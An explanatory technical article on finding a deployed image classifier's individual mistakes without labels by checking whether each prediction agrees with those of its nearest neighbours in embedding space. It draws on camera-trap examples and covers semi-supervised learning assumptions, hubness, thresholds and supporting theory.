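# Detecting a deployed classifier's errors without labels by checking agreement among nearest neighbours

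## The problem of finding a classifier's mistakes without labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. SpeciesNet, which Google built for wildlife research, names the animal in each photograph from a camera trap (a motion-triggered camera, usually mounted on a tree). *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet has 2,498 categories and can process at least 250,000 images a day on a low-end gaming graphics card. On test images from camera-trap projects held out of training, it gave a species name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right. At those rates, a collection of 100,000 animal photographs would get about 4,600 wrong species names, mixed in with about 78,000 right ones.

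Finding them takes people who look at the pictures. Daniel Thornton, an ecologist quoted in Washington State University's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026), puts the usual wait at six to seven months and sometimes a year, even with a team of undergraduates doing the work. Thornton's group then ran SpeciesNet with no human review at all, on pictures from Washington state, Montana and Guatemala. Its conclusions about where animals live, and why, matched those from expert labels in roughly 85–90% of cases. That is a good reason to skip the human step, and a project that skips it will never learn the true classes of most of its pictures. (Thornton's statistical models pool repeated sightings, so they tolerate scattered mistakes. Somebody who wants to know whether one particular photograph shows a jaguar has no such cushion.)

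A classifier's published accuracy is only a rough guide to its accuracy on a new collection. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet was strictly correct on only 59.0% of 20,212 hand-verified British images, partly because it often returns a broader group than the species. The paper also describes an older experiment on Canadian park images, in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the camera locations used in training to 68.7% at unseen ones.

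The lack of labels is a general problem that extends beyond wildlife. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes true labels in production as delayed, costly or unavailable. It adds that in medicine, a system's recommendation may change the very outcome that would have served as the label. Waiting for labels can also defeat the purpose of monitoring. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) modelled a mental-health classifier that slowly gets worse, with an alarm that would go off if precision dropped by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. When labels were delayed by months or years, as real mental-health outcomes are, it never went off before the simulation ended.

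One proposed method compares each prediction by the deployed model (the classifier under test) with the predictions for the most similar inputs. It flags a prediction as likely to be wrong when they differ.

### Errors, embeddings and neighbours

A natural error is a misclassification of an input that nobody has manipulated. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) shows typical examples from DeepFaune-SSA, another camera-trap classifier, which labelled a vervet monkey as a baboon, a motion-blurred hyena as a jackal, and an eland standing too close to the camera as a bongo. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The mildest attack in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

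Finding similar inputs requires a measure of similarity. Raw pixels are a poor basis for one because two photographs of the same zebra can differ at almost every point. An embedding is a function that turns an input into a vector, or list of numbers, so that we can measure distances between inputs. The vector is also called an embedding. Many classifiers compute one before choosing a class. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), for example, trained a network that represents each image with 512 numbers just before it chooses a class. Other embeddings come from separate models such as DINOv2, which learned general visual features from a very large collection of unlabelled images.

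An input's nearest neighbours are the inputs in a stored reference pool whose vectors are closest to its own. Neighbour agreement is the share of the *k* nearest neighbours whose label or prediction matches the classifier's prediction for that input.

### The cluster assumption and its change of use

The usual justification for using neighbours to judge correctness is the cluster assumption. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) states roughly that points in the same cluster are likely to be of the same class, where a cluster is a dense region of the data.

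The cluster assumption is closely related to three others. The smoothness assumption holds that two nearby points in a dense region should get nearby outputs, and Ouali and colleagues treat the cluster assumption as a special case of it. Low-density separation expresses the cluster assumption in terms of the boundary between classes, which should run through a sparse region because a boundary through a dense one would cut a cluster in two. The manifold assumption holds that inputs with thousands of raw dimensions lie roughly on a surface with far fewer. In the version given in *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2021), points close together on that surface have similar classes. The manifold assumption matters for the choice of embedding because distance along the surface may be a good guide to class even though distance in the raw space is a poor one.

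Researchers first used these assumptions to learn from few labels. Semi-supervised learning, which Yang and colleagues date to the 1970s, trains a classifier on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. A standard toy example has two interlocking crescents of points, with three labelled points on each. A classifier trained on only those six points draws a border that cuts across the crescents, but one also trained on the unlabelled points can place its border in the empty gap between them. Label propagation, one of the older methods, spreads labels from the labelled points to similar points, and from those to others, while keeping the original labels fixed.

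The assumption can be false, and Yang and colleagues warn that unlabelled data may then make a classifier worse. Chemistry is a hard case because a minor change to a molecule's structure can drastically alter its properties, as Tirsgaard, Fredsgaard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus*. They still list smoothness and clustering as the basis of semi-supervised learning.

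Checking a deployed classifier also relies on the assumption that inputs in the same cluster share a class. Training uses this assumption to extend a few trusted labels to other inputs, whereas checking starts with a prediction for every input and can't trust any of them. If two inputs in a cluster have different predictions and the cluster really has a single class, at least one of the predictions is wrong. The assumption doesn't determine which, so the check also has to assume that the majority prediction is correct.

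Agreement within a cluster does not show that its predictions are correct. The classifier may mislabel every point in the cluster the same way, leaving no disagreement to find. Semi-supervised learning has a similar problem. Tirsgaard and colleagues describe how a model that trains on its own confident guesses can reinforce a mistake and pass it on, which they call confirmation bias. Human labels in the reference pool partly protect against this problem, but a pool with only the classifier's own predictions has no such protection. Measuring how often points in the same cluster share a class, and how much agreement can then reveal about errors, requires formal versions of the assumption that they are "likely" to do so, with numbers in place of that word.

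### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The check is meant to identify which individual predictions are wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, define success at this as a small total of unflagged errors and wrongly flagged correct predictions.

Estimating a classifier's overall accuracy is easier than finding its individual mistakes, and the only output is one number. A method can estimate accuracy perfectly without identifying any errors. If 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong and a method flags 50 correct ones instead, its accuracy estimate of 95% is exactly right, but it has found none of the errors. When people can label a few inputs to estimate accuracy, the problem becomes choosing which ones to label. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*,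 Marsigli (2026) works out how to allocate a limited number of labels when errors are extremely rare.

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input is unlike the training data, without considering the classifier's answer. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) review 136 works and note that engineers use changes in the data as a proxy for accuracy because true labels are often unavailable at runtime. The proxy is loose because a classifier can mislabel an ordinary photograph of a vervet monkey as a baboon and correctly label a zebra in unfamiliar snow.

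Finding wrong labels in a dataset is a different problem, since labels exist but are in doubt. Camera-trap labels, for example, often come from volunteers who disagree with one another. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) trained models under different thresholds of volunteer agreement for accepting a label. Checking agreement among neighbours can help here too, and the arithmetic is almost the same, with a person's label replacing the classifier's prediction. But success at catching volunteers' mistakes is weak evidence that the method will catch a neural network's, because the network's mistakes may depend on the same features that make two inputs neighbours.

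### What "label-free" can mean

Papers use "label-free" and "without labels" for at least three different amounts of help.

In the strictest version of the problem, the only labels are those used to train the classifier. The check can use only a pool of deployment inputs, their embeddings and the classifier's predictions. Few guarantees exist for this setting, and they tend to be weaker than a guarantee of correctness. For instance, Kalita and Singh derive a certificate whose calibration set needs no labels. It certifies that a few mild changes to an image will not alter the prediction, but wrong predictions can meet this condition as easily as correct ones.

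More often, the deployment inputs have no labels but the labelled training set is still available. Chen and colleagues' method trains new models on that set and finds inputs on which those models disagree with the classifier under test. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor that needs no deployment labels, and no training data once monitoring begins. However, it is designed to detect a decline in performance across the whole stream, not individual errors.

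The loosest usage of "without labels" allows a small labelled set for choosing the threshold, the score beyond which a prediction is flagged. The size of that set matters. Gogulapati wanted a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong, and tried to obtain it with 250, 500 and 1,000 labelled images. With 250, no threshold tried gave that guarantee for a score based on distance in the embedding. A camera-trap project with no labelled images from its new site cannot run that experiment, and a threshold borrowed from another site comes without the guarantee.

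### Softmax confidence and the confident error

Any check has to beat something that costs nothing. A neural classifier computes a raw score *z* for each class, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest *p*, and that *p* is the softmax confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that this confidence tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Flagging predictions below a confidence threshold has been the standard baseline ever since, and it has been hard to beat. Google's *SpeciesNet* bases its decisions on scores of this general kind. According to its documentation, it falls back to a broader group when its species score is too low, and accepts a prediction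 of "blank" with a score above 0.99 regardless of its separate animal detector's output.

Softmax confidence can be high even when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a vervet monkey raw scores of 5 for baboon, 2 for vervet monkey and 0 for impala. Its softmax confidence in "baboon" is then about 0.95. This confidence is calculated only from the classifier's own scores, so errors in the scores carry over to it, and a rule that flags low confidence misses the mistake. Such scores can also vary very little. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that its detector had a mean confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 for every species when run on the project's own collection of 48,165 labelled instances, and cautions that "a detector can be confidently wrong".

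Confident errors are a minority, but they are the ones the baseline misses. In a typical run, Kalita and Singh found about 15 errors among 600 predictions with a confidence of 0.90 or more. Rescaling the confidences to better match the true accuracy hardly helps, because it leaves their order almost unchanged.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give a geometric reason to look beyond confidence. One of the networks they tested represents each image as an embedding of 768 numbers, whereas confidence is a single number. Around any given image, a small step in one direction changes the confidence to first order, while a small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves the confidence almost unchanged. The embedding preserves differences along those 767 directions, so two images with equal confidence can still have quite different neighbours. Experiments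 have to show whether this extra information bears on correctness, and Shin and Kim found much of it redundant.

### Measuring how well a check works

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect check scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Gogulapati's classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, which gives about 6.6 million pairs of wrong and correct predictions. Softmax confidence ordered 92% of these pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.92. Shin and Kim tested softmax confidence on shifted images (corrupted photographs, drawings and deliberately hard cases) and measured AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.85 on three networks.

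A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank cases in the wrong order. When Kalita and Singh used softmax confidence to tell attacked images from clean ones under their mildest attack, the value was 0.37, so the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. The measure also shows why the four tasks should be kept separate. Shin and Kim tested a well-known method for spotting unfamiliar inputs, which measures how far an image lies from the centre of each class. When they used it to find errors, it scored 0.42 on one network and 0.81 on another.

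AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, but their rarity matters a great deal to a person reviewing the flags. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that are flagged. Some papers combine the two into a single figure, F1, which is high only when both are high. Suppose a check flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct predictions. With 10,000 predictions and SpeciesNet's published error rate of 5.5%, it would flag 440 errors and 945 correct predictions, a precision of 32%. If the error rate were 1%, the same check would have the same AUROC but would flag 80 errors and 990 correct predictions. Precision would fall to about 7%, and a reviewer would have to open about thirteen photographs to find each mistake, instead of about three.

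## How a neighbour-agreement check is run

The check needs a trained classifier *f*, a reference pool and at least one embedding. A camera-trap project with 100,000 unlabelled photographs could run it in six steps:

1. Build the reference pool by storing every photograph together with the classifier's prediction for it.
2. Embed every photograph with each of *m* embeddings.
3. For each photograph *x* and each embedding *j*, find the *k* other photographs whose vectors are closest to that of *x*.
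4. Compute the neighbour agreement *a*ⱼ(*x*) in each embedding.
5. Combine the *m* agreements into one score, for example by taking their mean.
6. Flag the prediction for *x* if the score is below a threshold.

In symbols, step 4 is

*a*ⱼ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (number of neighbours *z* with *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*))

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a search over a pool that contains *x* returns *x* as its own closest match. Since *x* always agrees with itself, an agreement of 0/5 becomes 1/5. In *MGKDB*, Michoski, Hatch and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to a database of fusion-plasma simulations, with rule-based class labels in place of predictions. They request *k* + 1 neighbours and discard the simulation itself. They also replaced an earlier statistic that measured only how uniform a neighbourhood was. A simulation surrounded entirely by another class would score 1 on that statistic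 but 0 on the formula above.

Near-copies are a related problem. A camera trap often takes several frames each time it triggers, so a photograph's closest matches may be the frames from a second before and after. The classifier will probably make the same mistake on all of them, so the wrong label will have high agreement. Skipping neighbours from the same burst is a simple fix. Simulation archives have near-copies too. Michoski and colleagues found 4,101 distinct configurations among the 24,563 records in the fusion database when they ignored one parameter, which researchers usually vary in a scan.

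### Variants of the score

If the pool has true labels *y*, the check can compare the prediction for *x* with those:

*a*ⱼ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (number of neighbours *z* with *y*(*z*) = *f*(*x*))

This version needs a labelled collection (in practice, often the training set) that resembles the deployment inputs. If all the labelled photographs come from Canadian parks, the nearest ones to a photograph from Guatemala may be too different to be much help in checking its prediction. The version that uses predictions needs no labels and can use neighbours from the same cameras, but some of those neighbours will have wrong predictions.

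Another variant gives a yes-or-no answer. *KG-Neighbor* (2026), which describes a way to draw maps of embeddings, marks a point as mismatched when its class differs from the most frequent class among its *k* neighbours. With two classes and an odd *k*, this is the same as flagging every agreement below 0.5. With more classes, the two rules can differ. Suppose the classifier predicts "vervet monkey" for one photograph, and 60% of that photograph's neighbours have the prediction "baboon" and 40% "vervet monkey". It predicts "impala" for a second photograph, whose neighbours' predictions are 34% "impala", 33% "eland" and 33% "zebra". *KG-Neighbor*'s rule marks only the first photograph as mismatched, although the second has the lower agreement.

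Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022) give this example with abstract classes in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, which describes a method that looks for wrong labels in datasets. They divide the agreement by the length of the vector of all the class shares. The vervet monkey then scores 0.55 and the impala 0.59, so the vervet monkey is more suspicious.

### A worked example

Take *k* = 5, three embeddings and a threshold of 0.5.

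| Input | Embedding 1 | Embedding 2 | Embedding 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| B | 5/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Input A is a photograph of a vervet monkey that the classifier labels "baboon". The classifier predicts "vervet monkey" for most of the similar photographs, so the check flags A whether it uses the mean or the minimum.

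Input B passes if the score is the mean and is flagged if the score is the minimum. We can't tell from the numbers which result is right, because embedding 3 may capture a detail of the animal that the other two miss, or it may just group photographs by background vegetation.

Input C is another vervet monkey misclassified as a baboon, but this time the classifier has made the same mistake on every similar photograph in the pool. C therefore gets a perfect score, and no threshold can flag it without flagging every other input too. If the pool had true labels and C's neighbours were all labelled "vervet monkey", C would score 0.

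### Choosing the embedding, the distance and *k*

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, note that a poor choice of embedding or distance can make prediction from neighbours impossible. They suggest looking at the neighbours to diagnose this. A project could look at the neighbours of a few dozen photographs, and try another embedding if the neighbours share a photograph's background but show different animals. Using the classifier's own embedding takes no extra computation, but the classifier computes its prediction from that embedding, so inputs that are close together tend to get the same prediction, right or wrong.

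The usual distances are Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. For vectors *u* and *v* of length 1,

‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*)

so both distances give the same neighbours. They can disagree only if the vectors have different lengths. Speed may matter more: 100,000 photographs form about 5 billion pairs, and the search has to cover them once per embedding. Chen and Shah describe approximate methods that avoid most of these comparisons, such as locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket.

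A larger *k* averages out more of the noise in the vote but brings in more distant neighbours. Zhu and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula for two classes. Let δₖ be the chance that an input and its *k* neighbours do not all have the same true class. The chance that the majority vote is right is then at least (1 − δₖ) times the chance that most of the *k* + 1 labels are right. If 40% of labels are wrong, the majority is right 54% of the time with six labels (*k* = 5) and 83% of the time with 21 labels (*k* = 20). The larger *k* therefore helps unless mixed neighbourhoods become much more common. In their example, with δ₅ = 20%, it stops helping once δ₂₀ exceeds 47%.

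Most deployed classifiers are far more accurate than that. If 5% of predictions are wrong, independently of one another, a majority of six is right 99.8% of the time. A larger *k* then adds little accuracy and brings in more distant neighbours. Mistakes need not be independent, however, as Input C shows. A small *k* also makes the scores coarse. With *k* = 5 and one embedding, only six values are possible, so moving the threshold past one of them can add or remove many flags at once. Zhu and colleagues used *k* = 10 in their main experiments, as did Guha, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Embroid*, a method that uses neighbours in several embeddings to correct a language model's text classifications.

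### Rare classes

Suppose the classifier predicts "jaguar" for only four photographs in the pool. Each can have at most three neighbours with that prediction, so with *k* = 10 its agreement can't exceed 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags all four, even if every one is a jaguar. More generally, if *n* inputs in the pool share a prediction, each one's agreement is at most (*n* − 1)/*k*.

Classes with more members can have a milder form of this problem. Tomašev and Mladenić (2013), in *Class Imbalance and The Curse of Minority Hubs*, explain that members of a denser class often appear among the neighbours of points in a sparser one where the two overlap. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) describes neighbour methods as particularly brittle when classes are very unequal in size, and attributes this to their reliance on hand-set values such as *k* and the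 distance threshold.

One remedy is to compare a neighbourhood with the whole pool instead of with a fixed number. Guha and colleagues do this for tasks with two classes. If a classifier predicts "jaguar" for 2% of the pool but for 30% of the neighbours of *x*, their rule counts that neighbourhood as a vote for "jaguar". They report that this setting works well without tuning, but their 95 benchmark tasks had classes of equal size, so the results are weak evidence for how it performs on rare classes. Zhu and colleagues instead rank each input only against others with the same label.

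### Mean, minimum or weighted vote

The minimum catches errors that show up in only one embedding, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose each of three embeddings alone would flag 10% of correct predictions. The minimum also flags 10% if all three flag the same ones, but it flags 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, if their false alarms are independent. To compare the two rules fairly, the minimum should therefore have a lower threshold, so that both produce the same number of flags.

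A weighted vote lies between these rules. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, input B would score 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, just under the threshold. Without labelled examples, it is hard to know that embedding 3 deserves the weight of 0.6. Guha and colleagues estimate their weights without labels, from the pattern of agreement among the votes.

### Setting a threshold and reading the flags

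Suppose 5% of 10,000 predictions are wrong, and the check flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions (its false-alarm rate). It then flags 300 errors and 950 correct predictions, so its precision is 24% (300 of 1,250).

The check is useful to a human reviewer because about one in four flagged predictions is wrong, compared with one in twenty overall. The error rate among unflagged predictions is 2.3%. Automatically replacing every flagged prediction with the neighbours' majority class could raise the overall error rate from 5% to 11.5%, because it would fix at most 300 errors and could introduce 950 new ones. To reach 50% precision while still catching 60% of errors, the check would need a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%.

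Without labels, the project knows only that the check produced 1,250 flags. A classifier with no errors, checked with a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, would produce the same number, so the project can't tell from the flag count whether the threshold is good. The simplest defensible policy is to set the threshold by how many photographs reviewers have time to open. If they have time for 500, they open the 500 with the lowest scores.

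Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, had a similar problem with 870,514 apps. Each app's label records whether it disappeared from the store, which is an unreliable sign of whether it broke the rules. One of their three detectors flags an app if most of its nearest neighbours have the opposite label. Another requires the user to set in advance what share of apps to flag. People normally estimate that share from trusted labels, but these labels were in doubt, so the researchers reported results for five values between 1% and 20%. They define a flag as "a suspicion, not a verdict". For all three detectors, dropping the flagged apps from the training data did not improve a model that predicts removals from the store.

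Zhu and colleagues choose how many labels to flag by using the labels of neighbouring inputs to estimate what fraction of each class's labels is wrong. They then flag that fraction, starting with the lowest scores. They treat the labels in a neighbourhood as independent observations of one true class, which may be reasonable for mistakes by human labellers but is doubtful for a classifier given almost the same image several times. For input C, the estimate would count a whole neighbourhood of errors as correct.

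A few labels are enough to estimate precision, but not recall. If reviewers label 100 randomly chosen flagged photographs and find 24 errors, the 95% confidence interval for precision is roughly 16% to 33%. To estimate recall, they also need to know how many errors the check missed. In the example, it missed 200 among 8,750 unflagged photographs. A random sample of 100 unflagged photographs would contain about two errors on average, and about one sample in ten would contain none.

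### Hubs

When embeddings have hundreds of numbers, some inputs in the pool influence the scores far more than others. Let *N*ₖ(*x*) be the number of other inputs that have *x* among their *k* nearest neighbours. Its average over the pool is *k*, since every input has exactly *k* neighbours. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) showed that these counts become very unequal in high dimensions. A few points, called hubs, are neighbours of very many others, while antihubs are neighbours of almost none.

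They demonstrated this with 10,000 random points and *k* = 5. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, was 0.12 in three dimensions and 5.4 in a hundred. Hubs arise because a point near the centre of the data is, on average, closer to the other points than a point further out is. In high dimensions nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the centre, but some are still slightly closer, and Radovanović and colleagues proved for normally distributed data that their advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Real data usually form several clusters, and the hubs then tend to lie near the cluster centres. Compressing the vectors helped little on real data until so few dimensions were left that the compression risked losing information.

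Modern embeddings have hubs too. *GICDM* (2026) measured them in several image encoders and one audio encoder. In the least affected case, DINOv2 on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), the top 1% of images still appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared in no list.

If each input's list has five neighbours, an image that appears four times as often as average is on 20 lists. If its prediction is wrong, it can lower the agreement of up to 20 correct predictions by one neighbour out of five. Antihubs appear on no lists, so their predictions never affect another input's score, but the check can still score the antihubs themselves.

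Hubs can make the neighbour vote much less accurate. Tomašev and Mladenić describe a set of 2,731 images in which a file error had turned five images into vectors of zeros. The five became hubs, and a classifier that took the majority label of the five nearest neighbours was right only 21.2% of the time. Without those five images, its accuracy was around 90%. A check against the faulty vote would have flagged 79% of a perfect classifier's predictions. Tomašev and Mladenić add that in practice hubs are usually not faulty images, and that it is very hard to predict which points will become hubs.

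Hubs are easy to look for, though, because computing *N*ₖ takes no labels. A common rule is to count a point as a hub if its *N*ₖ is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Radovanović and colleagues gave less weight to "bad" hubs, those that often appear as neighbours of points from other classes, and this made nearest-neighbour classification more accurate on the six datasets they plotted. But identifying bad hubs requires true labels.

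Other remedies change the distances and need no labels. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides them into centring methods and scaling methods, which adjust distances to correct for some points being close to everything. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven remedies, including mutual proximity, which treats two points as close only if each is unusually close to the other.

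### Measuring violations of the cluster assumption

Hubs do most damage when neighbours often belong to different classes. Radovanović and colleagues measured how far a dataset departs from the cluster assumption with a cluster assumption violation coefficient:

CAV = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the number of pairs of points that are in the same cluster but have different true classes, and *b* is the number of pairs in the same cluster with the same class. A value of 0 means that every cluster has a single class. Because the coefficient counts pairs, it rises quickly as classes mix. For example, a cluster of eight baboons and two vervet monkeys has 16 mixed pairs out of 45, which gives a CAV of 0.36. The result also depends on the number of clusters. Radovanović and colleagues used the standard *K*-means algorithm to make three times as many clusters as there were classes.

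They also measured the share of neighbour pairs whose true classes differ, using *k* = 10. A perfect classifier's average agreement would be one minus this share, so the share shows how many false alarms to expect from the data alone. Across 50 datasets, the share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the CAV. For a collection of newsgroup posts on 20 topics, the CAV was 0.53 and the share was 52%, so even a perfect classifier would have had an average agreement of 0.48. For handwritten digits recorded with a pen, the CAV was 0.16 but the share was 1.4%. The digit clusters were much more mixed than the neighbourhoods inside them, so a moderate CAV does not rule out a neighbour check.

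Neither the CAV nor the share of mismatched neighbours was correlated with the number of dimensions. High dimensionality instead concentrates the mismatches on the hubs.

Both measures need true labels, so a project can compute them only on a labelled collection and has to assume that its deployment inputs behave similarly. Using the classifier's predictions in place of the labels does not remove the need for them. If the classifier identified all ten animals in the earlier cluster as baboons, the CAV would drop from 0.36 to 0, even though its predictions for the two vervet monkeys would still be wrong.

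## What theory says agreement can reveal about error

Disagreement within a cluster can prove that a classifier makes at least a certain number of errors, but agreement can't prove that it makes few. Both results follow from simple counting once the cluster assumption is stated precisely.

### A precise cluster assumption

In one early wording of the cluster assumption, two points should have the same label if some path between them passes only through regions of relatively high density. Rigollet, in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* (2007), pointed out that this wording doesn't define what "the same label" means when an input's class is partly random, or how high a density must be to count as "relatively high".

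Rigollet's version covers two classes, 0 and 1. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of inputs at *x*, and η(*x*) the probability that an input at *x* belongs to class 1. The user picks a density threshold λ, and each connected piece of the region where *p*(*x*) ≥ λ is a cluster. The assumption is that within each cluster, η(*x*) is either at least 1/2 everywhere or below 1/2 everywhere.

The assumption requires the same class to be the more likely one throughout a cluster, which is much weaker than requiring the cluster to have only one class. Suppose 55% of the photographs at every point of a cluster show baboons and 45% show vervet monkeys. The cluster satisfies the assumption, but even a classifier that labelled every photograph correctly would give neighbouring photographs the same label only about half the time. Checking for errors this way therefore requires knowing how mixed the clusters are,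 as well as whether they satisfy the assumption.

Lowering λ brings more inputs into clusters, but the clusters also grow and merge, which makes the assumption harder to satisfy. Inputs in regions sparser than λ belong to no cluster, so the assumption doesn't apply to them, and Rigollet concluded that unlabelled data can't speed up learning there. A neighbour check has the same limitation, and its scores don't show which inputs are affected. A photograph of an animal in a very odd pose still has five nearest neighbours, however distant, and gets an agreement score like any other input.

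A recent version changes how distance works. Tan and Zang (2026), in *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance*, define clusters with the Fermat distance, which makes a path shorter when it runs through dense regions. Each small step along a path costs its length divided by a power of the local density:

cost of a path = ∫ (length of step) / *p*^((α − 1)/*d*)

Here *d* is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, and α ≥ 1 controls how much density matters. The distance between two points comes from the path between them with the smallest density-weighted length (the full definition also has a constant factor and a final root). With α = 1, density has no effect and this is the ordinary distance along the surface.

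This distance can be computed without estimating the density. The usual method, which Tan, Jian and Zang (2026) give in *Semi-supervised Classification for Noisy Functional Data with Application to Astronomical Spectra*, is to raise each step length in a chain of data points between the two inputs to the power α, add up the results, and take the smallest total over all such chains. Suppose α = 2 and two photographs are 10 units apart with nothing near them. Their distance is 10² = 100. If nine other photographs lie evenly spaced between them, a chain of ten steps of length 1 connects them, and the distance falls to 10 × 1² = 10.

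For Tan and Zang, a cluster is a region in which the cheapest path between any two points stays inside the region and never drops below a fixed density. Their assumption is that

|2η(*x*) − 1| > ε₀

for every *x* in a cluster and some ε₀ above zero. With ε₀ = 0.2, the majority class has a probability above 60% at every point. Rigollet's version lets η(*x*) come arbitrarily close to 1/2, so this one is slightly stronger, though Tan and Zang note that one can always get it from Rigollet's by shrinking the clusters a little. They illustrate it with two classes on a globe, one centred on each pole. The clusters are the caps beyond 30° north and 30° south. With their settings, the majority class accounts for 99.3% of the points at the edge of a cap and for 50% at the equator, which lies outside both clusters.

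Since the Fermat distance uses no labels, a neighbour check could use it instead of Euclidean or cosine distance. There is a catch with noisy inputs. Tan and colleagues applied the distance to star spectra, where the computer first has to reconstruct each curve from noisy readings, and the reconstruction errors add up as the pool grows. In their simulations, unlabelled data improved accuracy only when each curve had relatively many readings. (Both papers use the distance to train classifiers. Neither uses it to check one.)

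### Testing the assumption with pairs of points

How far a set of labels departs from the assumption is easy to define once the clusters are fixed. Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011), in *Active Property Testing*, take the share of all inputs that lie in cluster *i* and have label 1, the share that lie in cluster *i* and have label 0, and keep the smaller of the two. The total over all clusters is the distance from the assumption:

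distance = Σᵢ min(*p*ᵢ₁, *p*ᵢ₀)

This is also the smallest share of labels that must change to make every cluster uniform. δ denotes the distance of the true labels.

Balcan and colleagues test whether δ is zero by drawing a random input *x* and a second input from the same cluster, then obtaining and comparing their true labels. They repeat this a number of times and reject the assumption that δ is zero if the labels in any pair differ.

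If a fraction *q* of a cluster belongs to its minority class, two random members differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is at least *q*, because *q* is at most 1/2, and at most 2*q*. Averaged over clusters, the probability that a pair differs is therefore between δ and 2δ, where δ is the average of *q*. If δ is 5%, the probability that 22 pairs include at least one mismatch is more than two thirds. Checking those pairs takes 44 labels, regardless of the number of clusters.

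A tester can manage with few labels only if it can choose which inputs to label. When there are many clusters, randomly chosen inputs mostly fall in different ones, leaving few pairs from the same cluster to compare. Balcan and colleagues show that a tester limited to randomly chosen inputs needs a number of labels that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of clusters.

In real projects δ is seldom exactly zero, and the tester is only guaranteed to distinguish zero from a chosen value such as 5%. Even if δ were 1%, which would be excellent for a neighbour check, 22 pairs would have a 20% to 36% chance of including a mismatch. Counting mismatches is more useful. If experts label 200 pairs and find 6 mismatches, the observed mismatch rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 6.4%. Since δ can't exceed the true mismatch rate, 6.4% is a reasonable upper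 limit for δ.

The formula also works with the classifier's predictions in place of the true labels, so the distance can be computed without true labels. It doesn't require random pairs either, because the project already has a prediction for every photograph and can count the minority predictions in each cluster. The resulting distance, *d*(*f*), measures how well the classifier fits the assumption. Testing the assumption itself still requires true labels, as with the CAV.

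In *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, a survey of theoretical results, Mey and Loog (2020) conjecture that testing an assumption probably takes as many labels as learning a good classifier directly, which would defeat the purpose of testing. The pair tester looks like an exception. If each of 10,000 clusters could have either class, a learner would need labels from a large share of them, while the tester would still need 44 labels. However, the clusters must be found before the tester can be used. Mey and Loog cite Balcan and colleagues' work and leave its implications for semi-supervised learning as an open question.

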